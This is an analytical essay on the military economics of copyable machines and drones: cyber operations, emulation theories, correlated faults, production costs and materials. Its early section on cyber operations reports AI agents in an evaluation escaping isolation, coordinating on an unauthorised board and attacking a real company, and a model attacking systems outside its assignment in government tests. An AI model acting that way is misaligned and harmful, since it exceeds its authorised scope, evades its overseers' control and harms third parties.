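In a cyber operation, the attacker breaks into an enemy's computers to spy on them, disable them or change what they do. Software that can do this needs no platform, so *m* in the cost formula shrinks to the price of computing time, which the attacker can stop paying when the operation ends. If copying machine skill can produce military power anywhere, it should do so first in cyber operations.

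In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Hundreds of agents can evidently work on one target without a person coordinating them. But OpenAI had not chosen this target, and a general would not want agents to attack targets they had not been given.

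The other comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It put an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on systems outside its assignment by going through the target's software suppliers, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

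Running more copies raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If runs were independent, at least one of ten copies would complete such an attack 97% of the time with the newer model and 48% with the older one. Real attempts on one network are not independent, because the first failure may alert the defenders and every copy may get stuck at the same obstacle. The test rates combine the model's skill with its tendency to exceed its instructions, so they are a poor measure of what it could do when ordered to attack. Simulated networks also lack active defenders unless the testers add them.

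In the ChinaTalk interview, which predates these results, Horowitz warned that people overestimate how easily anyone can break into a well-defended network on demand. He mentioned Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as an example of how hard a successful attack can be. The newer results weaken his point about skill more than his point about preparation, since Stuxnet's makers had to know a great deal about one particular factory. Defenders can also run copies of the same models to find and repair weaknesses before an attack.

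Computing power limits the number of copies. If each copy needs *g* units of computing and the owner has *G*, at most *G/g* copies can run at once. A 700-gigabyte model needs at least nine processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. A group of nine can serve many agents, because they all use the same weights. If each group could run 50 agents (an invented figure), 90,000 processors could run 500,000. Processors that are running agents can't be used to train the next model, so an owner who runs the largest possible force now will have a less capable force later than if some of those processors had been used for training.

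### Older theories about copyable minds

Long before drones could recognise tanks, a small group of writers asked how power would change if minds could be copied. Most of them imagined whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. Nobody can do this yet or knows when it will be possible. Their arguments are still useful because they cover the most extreme case, in which a whole mind can be copied.

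The most detailed scenario is in economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. In it, companies scan perhaps a thousand exceptional people and make enormous numbers of copies. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, describes competing clans, each made up of billions of copies of one person. Most copies exist briefly to do a single task. Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that the time needed to grow humans is a big limit on how fast today's economy can grow. Without that limit, he estimates, the economy could double every month instead of every 15 years.

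In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that the owner of a brain emulation could save its state, test that state exhaustively for skill and loyalty, and then run any number of copies from it. Copies might diverge as they gained different experiences, so the owner would delete each one after a short period and replace it with a fresh copy from the same saved state. If the copies accepted deletion for the sake of the group, they would form what Shulman calls a superorganism, which could staff an ideologically uniform army.

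He then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. A population that cares about its individual lives would regard that as a catastrophe. A superorganism could rebuild the hardware with the spoils of war and restore its members from saved files, so it could treat the losses as routine, and mutual deterrence would fail.

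This argument applies only to a society made up of human-level machine minds. A government with ten million drones still governs people, who would die in the retaliation. The reasoning does apply to the fleet itself. If the target is valuable enough and the factories can replace the losses, a commander can order an attack that will lose 90% of the drones without having to persuade any of them.

Other steps in Shulman's argument are already ordinary practice. He proposed training thousands of copies by different methods and keeping the best performers, and developers of narrow software routinely do something similar with their models. Restoring a program to a saved state is even easier. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman stated the argument for any intelligent software able to replace human labour.

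Loyalty is the hardest part to apply to machines. A program that only recognises tanks has no loyalty to test, though it can still malfunction. The agents at OpenAI, which fall somewhere between such a program and an emulated person, show that copies can coordinate for purposes their owner did not intend. Shulman's exhaustive testing would have to detect that tendency before the copying, or the owner would have an army in which every soldier was unreliable.

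Hanson's monthly doubling depends on minds that can do nearly every job. Narrow software removes the limit set by how fast people can be raised, but only for the tasks it performs. If a fleet still needs ten people per aircraft for maintenance and transport, it can grow no faster than the supply of those people, however many pilots its owner can copy.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also doubts much of Shulman's case. He objects that copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge again, so an owner who keeps restoring one general-purpose mind loses what the specialists learned. He adds that shared values don't guarantee coordination, but accepts that workers copied from one intensely trained mind would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. His later chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) predicts that emulations would identify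 strongly with their teams.

Merging is less of a problem for today's software, because developers can pool the recordings from every front and train one model on all of them. A model trained for one front may still beat the general one there. The point about coordination holds for very simple machines. Horowitz suggests in the ChinaTalk interview that one person might oversee about 50 weapons designed not to communicate with each other, since the enemy could jam or hack any signal. If all 50 run the same program and have no way to divide up the targets, they might all attack the same truck.

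In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if attackers can easily steal computing time. The same applies to any software that fights or works, human-level or not. An attacker who takes over a data centre can run more copies of their own program there, which strengthens their force as well as weakening the victim's.

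They also argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived while computers were still slow, because its effects would then come gradually. Similarly, a breakthrough in military software would spread slowly if only a few machines could run it. If a million drones already had suitable computers, one update could reach them all, which is one way a state might gain a sudden lead in software.

### When every copy has the same fault

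Suppose that a force sends out 1,000 machines and each has a 5% chance of failing because of a software fault. If the failures are independent, as they might be if each machine had its own quirks, the force should expect to lose 50. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7.

Losses will nearly always fall between about 30 and 70, so a commander can plan for them by sending some spares.

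Now suppose that all 1,000 machines run the same program and the 5% is the chance that the day's conditions trigger a fault in it. The force loses nothing on 95% of days and all 1,000 machines on the other 5%. The average loss is still 50, but the standard deviation is now about 218. Spares with the same software do not help, because they have the same fault.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. If *p* is each machine's chance of failing and *ρ* is the correlation between any two failures, from 0 for independent to 1 for fully shared, the standard deviation is

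√(*n·p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

The standard deviation of losses rises from about 7 machines when losses are independent to about 69 when *ρ* is only 0.1. Building more machines doesn't solve this. As a fleet grows, the standard deviation shrinks as a percentage of the fleet if losses are independent, but with *ρ* at 0.1 it stays at roughly 7% however large the fleet gets.

Civilian computing has already had a failure of this kind. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. In war the 5% is not a fixed probability, because the enemy is looking for the fault. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that hides a tank from one drone can use it against all of them until the developers respond.

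Human armies have shared faults too, such as a bad doctrine that every officer learned at the same school. But soldiers who see a tactic fail can try something else that afternoon, without waiting for a new manual. The advantage of copied software is that once the developers have a correction, every machine they can reach gets it at the same time. A shared fault is most dangerous before the correction arrives, and in machines that are already in the air or out of contact.

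The usual response to this risk is to diversify the software. If the force divides its 1,000 machines equally among four independently developed programs, each with a 5% chance of a crippling fault, the chance of losing every machine falls from 5% to about one in 160,000. The chance of losing at least a quarter of them rises to about 19%, and the average loss remains 50 machines. Most commanders would probably accept more frequent setbacks in return for a much smaller chance of losing the whole force.

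A force that uses four different programs has to pay for all four, though, so the cost becomes *4F + n·m*. With *F* at $100 million per program and *m* at $50,000 per machine, a thousand machines cost $150 million with one program and $450 million with four. For 100,000 machines, the extra programs raise the cost from $5.1 billion to $5.4 billion, or about 6%. A large force can therefore afford different programs much more easily than a small one. The four programs also need separate tests, updates and expertise, and machines that run different software may work together badly.

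It is also difficult to write several versions of a program that fail independently. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, largely because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

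Trained models may also fail together because they share training data. The Ukrainian and British companies on Avengers AI Labs can write different programs, but if the frames they train on contain no example of a new decoy, all of their models may mistake it for a real target. Pooling data improves each model but also makes the models more alike. A force that wants diversity might have to withhold different footage from each developer, or use different sensors, such as radar on some drones and thermal cameras on others.

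Releasing updates in stages is cheaper. Developers install a new version on a few machines, watch how they perform, and then extend it to the rest. This catches accidental faults well, but it gives less protection against an enemy who finds a weakness and waits to exploit it until it will do the most damage.

### Theft, capture and imitation

The low cost of copying helps a thief as much as the owner. Somebody who copies a trained model gets the benefit of *F* without paying it, and the owner may never find out because, unlike a stolen tank, the original is still there. Shulman expected the incentive to pirate emulations to be unprecedented, because the stolen file would supply labour. Horowitz thinks that people who want AI companies' secrets already attack those companies every day, some of them possibly with state backing.

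Ukraine's protected system guards the training data, but the trained model has to be stored on the drone, and the enemy will recover some drones that crashed without exploding. Encryption can make the file hard to read, yet a drone that works without a link must carry everything it needs to decrypt and run its own software. Designers can make extracting the model slow and expensive, but they can hardly make it impossible for an enemy with a good laboratory and plenty of wreckage.

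An enemy that captures a drone's model could do more harm by studying it than by using it. Running the model on other drones may require the same cameras and computers, but engineers can immediately test it with thousands of paint schemes and decoys until they find one that defeats it. Capturing one machine can therefore expose a fault that all its copies share. However, without the owner's recordings, labels and developers, the stolen model will go out of date as the war changes, while the owner's keeps improving.

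Imitators can also train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a technique called distillation. In the ChinaTalk interview, the host, Jordan Schneider, says distillation lets rivals catch up in about three months, whereas catching up on the hydrogen bomb took about three years. He was talking about commercial AI models, which outsiders can query as often as they like. An enemy would have to capture a copy of a drone's control software before querying it.

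Countries also copy the machines themselves, though this takes longer than copying software. The Shahed-136 is an Iranian drone with a triangular wing and a rear propeller that flies hundreds of kilometres to a fixed target and explodes. It resembles the Israeli Harpy and a West German design of the 1980s, but it is uncertain how much Iran took from either. Russia began using it against Ukraine in September 2022 under the name Geran-2. Russia then built the drone in its own factory, with Iran's agreement and help, and modified it repeatedly.

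The United States copied Iran's Shahed drone. SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, first developed its version as a practice target for air defences. The attack version, LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), reportedly costs about $35,000. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025, and US Central Command announced in December that it had a squadron of them in the Middle East. American forces used LUCAS against Iran in early 2026.

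The American squadron was formed a little over three years after Russia first used the Shahed. Copying a file takes only minutes, but the delay was probably due more to the Pentagon being slow to want such a weapon than to difficult engineering. The Shahed is simple and uses many commercial parts, so engineers can learn most of what its makers know by examining a captured one. They can learn less from a more advanced aircraft. Iran captured an American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, in 2011 and later displayed aircraft of the same shape, but it has not shown that they match the original's sensors or its ability to avoid radar.

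A copied machine can also run better software than the original. The original Shahed drone flies to coordinates and cannot recognise anything, so it is of little use against a moving target. Horowitz asks listeners to imagine Shaheds with the kind of software that steers Ukraine's small drones over their last two kilometres. In 2025, Ukrainian officials reported finding cameras and commercial AI computers in the wreckage of some newer Russian versions.

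## Manufacturing the machines: cost, rate and materials

Once the control software exists, adding one more drone costs roughly what it costs to build it, since each drone needs its own motors, battery, camera, computer and warhead. In S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), an invitation to manufacturers, the Pentagon offers $4,500 for an attack drone with a range of up to about 20 km and $3,500 for one that can fight inside buildings and trenches. A munition adds $3,250, so an armed long-range drone costs $7,750.

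### Wright's law

Products usually get cheaper to make as factories gain experience. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Costs fall because workers make fewer mistakes, engineers remove unnecessary parts, and suppliers charge lower prices for bigger orders.

Wright's law is the generalisation that unit cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative output, which means everything built so far and not just this year's production. If the first unit costs *c₁* and the share is *L*, the *N*th unit costs

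*c₁ × N^(−b)*, where *b = −log₂(1 − L)*.

If unit cost falls 15% with each doubling of cumulative output, *b* is about 0.23. Ten doublings multiply the cost by 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. If the thousandth drone costs $5,000, the 1,024,000th should cost about $980.

The first 15% saving takes another 1,000 drones, but the tenth takes another 512,000. Drones therefore get cheaper slowly in a country that has already built millions. If Ukraine had built 6 million by the end of 2025 and built another 5.5 million in 2026, its total would not quite double, and the cost per drone would fall by about 14%.

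Switching to a new design also loses some of the practice gained in building the old one. According to Bondar (2026), Russia keeps changing the Geran, its version of Iran's Shahed drone. Parallel factories run competing designs and turn battlefield experience into production changes within weeks. Giving a drone a new engine, unlike installing new software, stops the assembly line. Vadym Skibitskyi, a deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that Russia cut production in July 2026 while it retooled for jet-powered models, according to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026).

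Prices are an imperfect test of the law. A Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN in 2025 that Russia paid about $200,000 for each Geran in 2022 and about $70,000 in 2025. If cost falls 15% with each doubling of cumulative output, a fall that large would require cumulative output to grow nearly 90-fold. But the 2022 price included the Iranian seller's profit, so much of the saving probably came from building the drone in Russia.

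### How many drones each country builds

Ukraine apparently builds more military drones than anyone else, though estimates of its output differ by a factor of two. The familiar figure of 4 million a year dates from late 2024. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed 10 million a year in July 2026 and set a target of 20 million. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* reports that Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million of these alone in 2026.

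Independent analysts put the total much lower, at roughly 4 million in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*. Some of the gap may exist because officials count what factories could build with enough funding. A deputy defence minister, Mstislav Banik, told NATO lawmakers that Ukraine could make 20 million a year if its allies committed enough money. Even the analysts' 2026 estimate comes to about 15,000 drones a day. A simple FPV drone usually costs a few hundred dollars without explosives.

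Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes between 1.2 and 1.8 million drones a year, according to TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*. Estimates of its long-range drone production conflict. Ukrainian intelligence counted about 5,500 a month in March 2026 and about 5,800 in August, slightly more than half of them jet-powered, according to UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia*. That is about 70,000 a year. In October the same agency gave a figure of 10,000 drones a month, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. It also put Russia's order for the year above 100,000, according to Katola (2026), *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*. The higher figure may include decoys and other types.

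LB.ua also cites a Politico estimate of 36,000 Gerans a year, or 3,000 a month. That looks too low, because Russia launched about 8,000 drones in May, although launches include decoys and stored drones. An analyst who tracks the factories by satellite doubted that Russia would build more than 200 attack drones a day by the end of 2026. That limit, about 6,000 a month, fits the August count best.

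Iran's own Shahed output is harder to establish, and the 2026 war with the United States presumably disrupted it. Outside estimates usually put the cost of building one Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000. Leaked documents about the Russian deal listed a price of $193,000 each for an order of 6,000, so an ally can pay far more for a drone than it costs to build.

China makes about 2 million drones a year by the usual estimate, and TechRadar describes most of them as civilian models for beginners. But Ukrainian and Russian factories assemble millions of drones from Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, so China can already make parts for a far larger military fleet than its own drone count suggests.

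### America's attempt to buy in bulk

The United States is trying to create a similar industry by promising to buy from it. Its Drone Dominance Program has four contests, called "gauntlets", in which soldiers fly competing drones and the best manufacturers receive orders. The original plan was to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion over two years, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The price per drone would fall from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders grew from 30,000 in the first phase to 150,000 in the last.

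The target has since shrunk. In early 2026 Owen West, who now runs the Pentagon's work on uncrewed systems, told the Senate that he intended to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. The budget is now $1.1 billion and the final price per drone about $3,000, according to *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The budget per drone has therefore risen from about $2,900 to as much as $5,500. This may be partly because the contracts now include munitions.

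Going from 30,000 drones to 340,000 takes about 3.5 doublings, so meeting the original price target required savings of 20% per doubling, the same as in Wright's aeroplanes. Meeting the revised target requires about 17%. The second contest's average price of $4,000, with another 60,000 drones, implies about 13%. These comparisons are rough because the Pentagon sets the prices and a company might accept a loss now in the hope of a larger order later. The Pentagon also divides its orders among several companies, and each learns mostly from the drones it builds itself.

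Deliveries have been slow. Breaking Defense (2026) found in June that the Pentagon had ordered about 20,000 drones from the first contest's winners, 10,000 fewer than it had predicted. The War Department nevertheless gives 30,000 as the number ordered. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that on August 25, more than five months after the contest, the programme's own tracker listed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered. The Pentagon had wanted all the drones delivered within 4.5 months, but only three of the eleven companies had delivered their full orders.

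The drones improved between contests. In the first, only 24% of drones flew 10 km. In the second, all 11 types that soldiers tested at long distance reached 15 km (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, a number Ukraine builds in about four days even by the analysts' lower estimate.

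One winner, the American company Neros, says its order for 14,000 drones and their payloads is worth more than $100 million, according to Defense Daily's *Neros Says Gauntlet II Order For Drones And Explosive Payloads*. At the official prices, the drones would cost $55 million. A munition for every drone would add $45.5 million, so the order presumably covers munitions for nearly all of them, though the rules require them for only 60%.

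Some of the capacity comes from Ukraine. The Pentagon received 2,000 drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones in July and later ordered 1,320 more, according to LB.ua's *F-Drones отримала від США додаткове замовлення на поставку FPV-дронів F10* (2026). The company still needed Ukraine's permission to export the second batch. Pentagon official Travis Metz expected the United States to have ordered fewer than 200,000 drones in total by February 2027.

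The programme is a small part of Pentagon spending. The department said on November 4, 2026 that it had invested more than $6 billion in uncrewed systems over the past year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. The Pentagon sent more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East during 2026, of which over 24,000 were counter-drone equipment and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones.

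### Why big aircraft get more expensive

In 1979 the Pentagon official Norman Augustine found that the price of a new American fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910, or roughly 12% a year. He joked that if the trend continued, the entire defence budget would buy just one aircraft by 2054, and the services would have to share it.

CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* extends the data to 2024. The F-35 cost $140 million on average when it entered service, and Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, expected the service's next crewed fighter to cost about $300 million. These prices are not adjusted for inflation and leave out development and maintenance. The estimate for sustaining the F-35 fleet over its life is $1.58 trillion. The Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal 2025, 72% fewer than in 1985.

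Augustine's law and Wright's law are compatible, because Wright's applies while a factory repeats one design and Augustine's applies when buyers demand a better one. But a more expensive design can lead to a smaller order, so cumulative output doubles fewer times and unit cost falls less.

Kendall estimated that each uncrewed jet in the programme that produced the YFQ-42A would cost $25 million to $30 million. That is about a tenth of the price of the planned crewed aircraft but about a fifth of the F-35's, and a smaller jet carries fewer weapons. A direct predecessor of this programme had aimed for $3 million, so the price of a "low-cost" uncrewed fighter rose about tenfold in eight years. At the rate Augustine found, it would have reached only about $7.5 million. The comparison is a little unfair because the Air Force came to want a more capable aircraft, although wanting more capability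 is also what made earlier fighters expensive.

CSIS points to the consolidation of the arms industry, contracts that reimburse a company's costs, and the way the Pentagon sets requirements. It argues that complexity alone is not the cause, since cars and computer chips became much better with almost no increase in cost. SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket and the smaller Falcon 1 for about $400 million in total. NASA's cost model predicted nearly $4 billion for the Falcon 9 alone under normal government management.

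| Machine | Approximate price | Number for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Ukrainian FPV drone, without explosive | $500 | 2,000,000 |
| American long-range FPV drone with munition | $7,750 | 129,000 |
| LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed | $35,000 | 28,600 |
| Uncrewed combat jet | $25–30 million | 33–40 |
| F-35 | $140 million | 7 |
| Planned crewed successor (2024 estimate) | $300 million | 3 |

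An uncrewed combat jet is much closer in price to an F-35 than to a LUCAS, and no air force could treat losing hundreds of them as routine. The comparison is rough, because the machines do different jobs and an American drone's price includes training and ground equipment.

Building aircraft for a shorter service life can save money when losses are high. If an aircraft has a chance *q* of being shot down on each flight, it lasts 1/*q* flights on average. At 3%, that is 33 flights, or about 67 hours if each takes two hours. The F-35's airframe is designed to last 8,000 hours, and most of that durability would be wasted on an aircraft that the enemy will probably shoot down within 100 hours. At a loss rate of 0.1%, the average rises to 2,000 hours and durability matters again.

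Pilots have to practise in peacetime, which wears out crewed fighters. Control software doesn't need practice flights, so an air force could keep many uncrewed jets in storage. Their operators and maintenance crews would still need practice, and no air force has flown these jets long enough to know how long they last.

### Parts and materials

A drone factory mostly assembles parts that other factories make. Roblin thinks America's deliveries were probably late because of a shortage of sensors, motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers and navigation systems that comply with the law against using Chinese components. Neros delivered on time under the same law, so companies can overcome the shortage, but it had started preparing for mass production earlier than most. For the second contest, the Pentagon tightened its rules to require batteries and motors from countries other than China and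 a few other adversaries.

Drone motors need strong magnets. An FPV drone has four motors, so ten million drones need 40 million motors. If each motor contains 10 grams of neodymium magnet, which is a rough guess, they need 400 tonnes of magnets. That is less than 0.2% of the more than 200,000 tonnes the world makes each year, but China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them.

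At 150 watt-hours each, ten million drone batteries would hold about as much energy as the batteries of 25,000 electric cars. China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells. A country that wants its own supply has to build cell factories, which the car industry can help pay for. It then has to find a company willing to make the unusual packs that drones use, which are light and high-power.

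Most of the chips in a cheap drone are older types that factories in many countries can make. The processors that run recognition software are harder to replace, because Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced ones. Thermal cameras often have germanium lenses. China, the largest producer of germanium, banned exports of it to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban about a year later.

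Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming, and each uses up its whole spool in one flight. A million drones with 20 km cables would need 20 million km of optical fibre, or about 4% of the roughly 500 million km that the world makes in a year. Drone makers would compete for it with telephone companies and data centres.

The munition on an armed long-range American drone costs $3,250, or 42% of the total. The Pentagon requires a warhead of at least 2 kg on these drones. If half of that is explosive, ten million drones would use 10,000 tonnes, enough to fill about 900,000 artillery shells. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, and the Army ordered a new plant in Kentucky only in November 2024. Explosives plants need special safety measures and plenty of empty land around them, so a country can't simply convert a car factory to make explosives.

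Long-range drones also need carbon fibre. Leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, describe a plant in Tatarstan that could raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia's secret drone math*). The plant would add 500 tonnes of fibre a year, enough for another 28,000 drones, according to an Institute for the Study of War analysis reported in UNIAN's *Россия прячет производство "Шахедов" под землей из-за ударов Украины*. That is about 18 kg per drone.

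China also supplied 46 tonnes of the raw material for this fibre early in 2026. Making a kilogram of carbon fibre takes about two kilograms of raw material, so the shipment would be enough for only about 1,300 drones. Russia must either have other supplies or use less carbon fibre in its current drones than the plans for the new plant imply.

There is enough of each of these materials for a fleet of ten million small drones, but China makes so many of the parts that it can restrict exports faster than its customers can build replacement factories. Both sides in Ukraine have this weakness. A stockpile helps for a few months, but an army that changes its designs every few weeks may have stored the wrong parts.

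### Robots that build robots

So far people have built the factories and done much of the work in them. If robots could do both, the number of machines could grow exponentially, because each new robot would help to make the next ones. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought divide this process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories doubles about once a year. Finally, if very small machines can build things molecule by molecule, doubling might take days or weeks.

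The third stage depends on technology that nobody has, and the argument for it relies on analogies to living things. The annual doubling is more useful for thinking about military power because it assumes roughly present-day physical technology, but it requires AI that can do all the thinking involved and robots that can do all the manual work.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses a different method and also estimates that physical output in a fully automated economy would double about every year, instead of every few decades. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the cognitive work that people do, could quickly obtain the robots it needs. It then calculates the growth rate from input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other.

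A simple version of the calculation shows what this requires. Suppose that in a year the existing machines can build new machines equal to a share *a* of the stock, while a share *d* wears out. The doubling time is about

*0.69/(a − d)* years.

If 3% of the machines wear out each year, they must build the equivalent of 72% of themselves annually to double every year. That output includes the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply them.

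The stock of industrial robots is growing far more slowly than that. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 installations in 2024 and about 4.7 million robots in use, 9% more than a year earlier. At that pace the stock doubles in about eight years. For it to double annually, installations would have to be about six times as large relative to the stock. Most of these robots are arms that weld, lift or assemble. People design the factories and install and repair the robots, so the figures don't show how fast a fully automated industry would grow.

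Three years of annual doubling would multiply a country's stock of machines by eight, while three years of 9% growth would add only about 30%. A country that started doubling a year late would have half the machines it could have had. The starting stock would matter too. China installed 295,000 of the robots in 2024 and the United States about 34,000. If both countries' stocks then doubled at the same speed, the ratio between them would stay the same, but the gap in numbers would double each time.

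The time needed to build factories is probably the most serious objection. Suppose the number of machines would double every year if new factories could open immediately. If each factory takes two years to build, the doubling time becomes two years, because the factories opening today were started two years ago by a much smaller industry. Advanced chip factories often take two to four years. Robots working at night and better planning by AI could shorten construction, but concrete would still need time to harden and engineers would still have to test the equipment.

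Russia's drone factories are an example of construction under wartime pressure. In late April 2026, Russia began developing a site of about 500 hectares at Alabuga in Tatarstan, including 42,000 square metres of underground space to protect future production from Ukrainian attacks. Builders, some from other countries, work around the clock, but the workshops were still unfinished in September and the additional carbon fibre will not all arrive until 2029. Automated builders might be much quicker, though they too would have to build underground, or defend what they built, if an enemy could reach the site.

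Mining is slow as well. The International Energy Agency found that major mines took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. The physicist interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* argues that scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier. He may well be right, since a rich automated economy could use poorer ores, recycle more and choose different materials, but new mines would still take time to open. AI or a wartime government could shorten the exploration, permitting and financing that take up much of those 16 years, though some of the time is spent digging the mine.

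An automated economy can also grow only as fast as its slowest essential input. If robot factories could double their capacity every year but the supply of chips doubled every three years, then after five years there would be enough factories for 32 times as many robots but chips for only about three times as many. Engineers could use fewer chips in each robot or find substitutes, but they would have to do this for every input that fell behind.

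Energy sets a limit that engineering can't remove. Output that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. If energy use grew in proportion, 12 or 13 doublings from today's level would require as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Growth would have to slow before then, though probably not soon enough to matter in a five-year war. Power stations and transmission lines would limit growth much sooner, because they take years to build. The Forethought interview suggests that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. That is reasonable if a better replacement is always a year away, but power stations that wear out sooner raise *d*, so the machines have to put more of their effort into replacing what they already had.

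## Speed, strength and endurance beyond human limits

A machine that costs as much as a trained soldier can still be worth buying if it does things no soldier can. An uncrewed vehicle doesn't have to keep people inside it conscious, cool and breathing, but its battery, structure and electronics have limits of their own, and a few of these are tighter than the human body's.

### The body's limits and the machine's

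Expert drone-racing pilots take an average of 220 milliseconds to move the controls in response to what they see, while Swift, racing software built by Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, takes 40 (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). At 100 km/h, a drone flies about 6 metres in 220 milliseconds and about 1 metre in 40.

Pilots measure acceleration in multiples of gravity, or g. Most untrained people black out at around 5 g, because the heart can't push enough blood up to the brain. A fighter pilot who wears a pressure suit and tenses the right muscles can take 9 g for several seconds. The electronics in a guided artillery shell survive more than 10,000 g when the gun fires.

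People also have to sleep. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid showed in 1997 that people who had stayed awake for 17 hours did as badly on a coordination test as people with 0.05% alcohol in their blood, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. A machine needs only energy and repairs. Even so, machines took decades to beat people at staying in the air. Two men set the record in 1959, taking turns to sleep in a small Cessna that they refuelled from a moving truck. In 2022 a solar-powered Zephyr drone flew for 64 days and came down a few hours short of that record. Another Zephyr broke it in 2025, but these aircraft weigh about 75 kg and can carry little more than a camera or a radio.

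Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that nobody can survive for long above a wet-bulb temperature (a measure that combines heat and humidity) of 35 °C. Soldiers in body armour have to stop work well below that temperature. Industrial computer chips work from −40 to 85 °C, but most lithium-ion batteries have to stay below about 60 °C, and they lose much of their capacity in a hard frost.

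Divers from the French company Comex worked 534 metres under the sea in 1988. Japan's uncrewed Kaiko reached the deepest point of the ocean, nearly 11,000 metres down, in 1995. Two men had already been there in 1960 inside a thick steel sphere, so people can reach that depth, but they need a heavy and expensive hull to protect them from the pressure.

A radiation dose of about 4 grays kills half of the people who receive it if they are not treated, while radiation-hardened chips can withstand 1,000 grays or more. Ordinary electronics tolerate much less than hardened chips. At Chernobyl in 1986, a West German robot soon failed on the roof of the reactor building, and thousands of men had to clear the debris in very short shifts.

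Fear is harder to measure. The psychiatrists Roy Swank and Walter Marchand estimated in 1946 that 98% of surviving soldiers broke down after 60 days of continuous combat. The estimate is rough, but no army expects people to fight indefinitely. A machine has no psychological breaking point and can't be frightened into taking cover, which is the purpose of much of the shooting in an infantry battle. Shots affect it only if they hit. But fear also makes soldiers careful, and a machine without it may drive into an obvious ambush.

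Finally, a crew adds weight and takes up space. The Black Hornet 3, a helicopter drone that soldiers use to look over walls, weighs 33 grams, and a pilot weighs more than 2,000 times as much. Much of a tank's armour is for protecting the crew, so an uncrewed vehicle with the same gun can be far lighter.

The need for sleep and the effects of fear are probably the human limits that matter most to an army, because they affect every soldier every day. The limit on how much acceleration people can withstand probably matters less, although it gets more attention.

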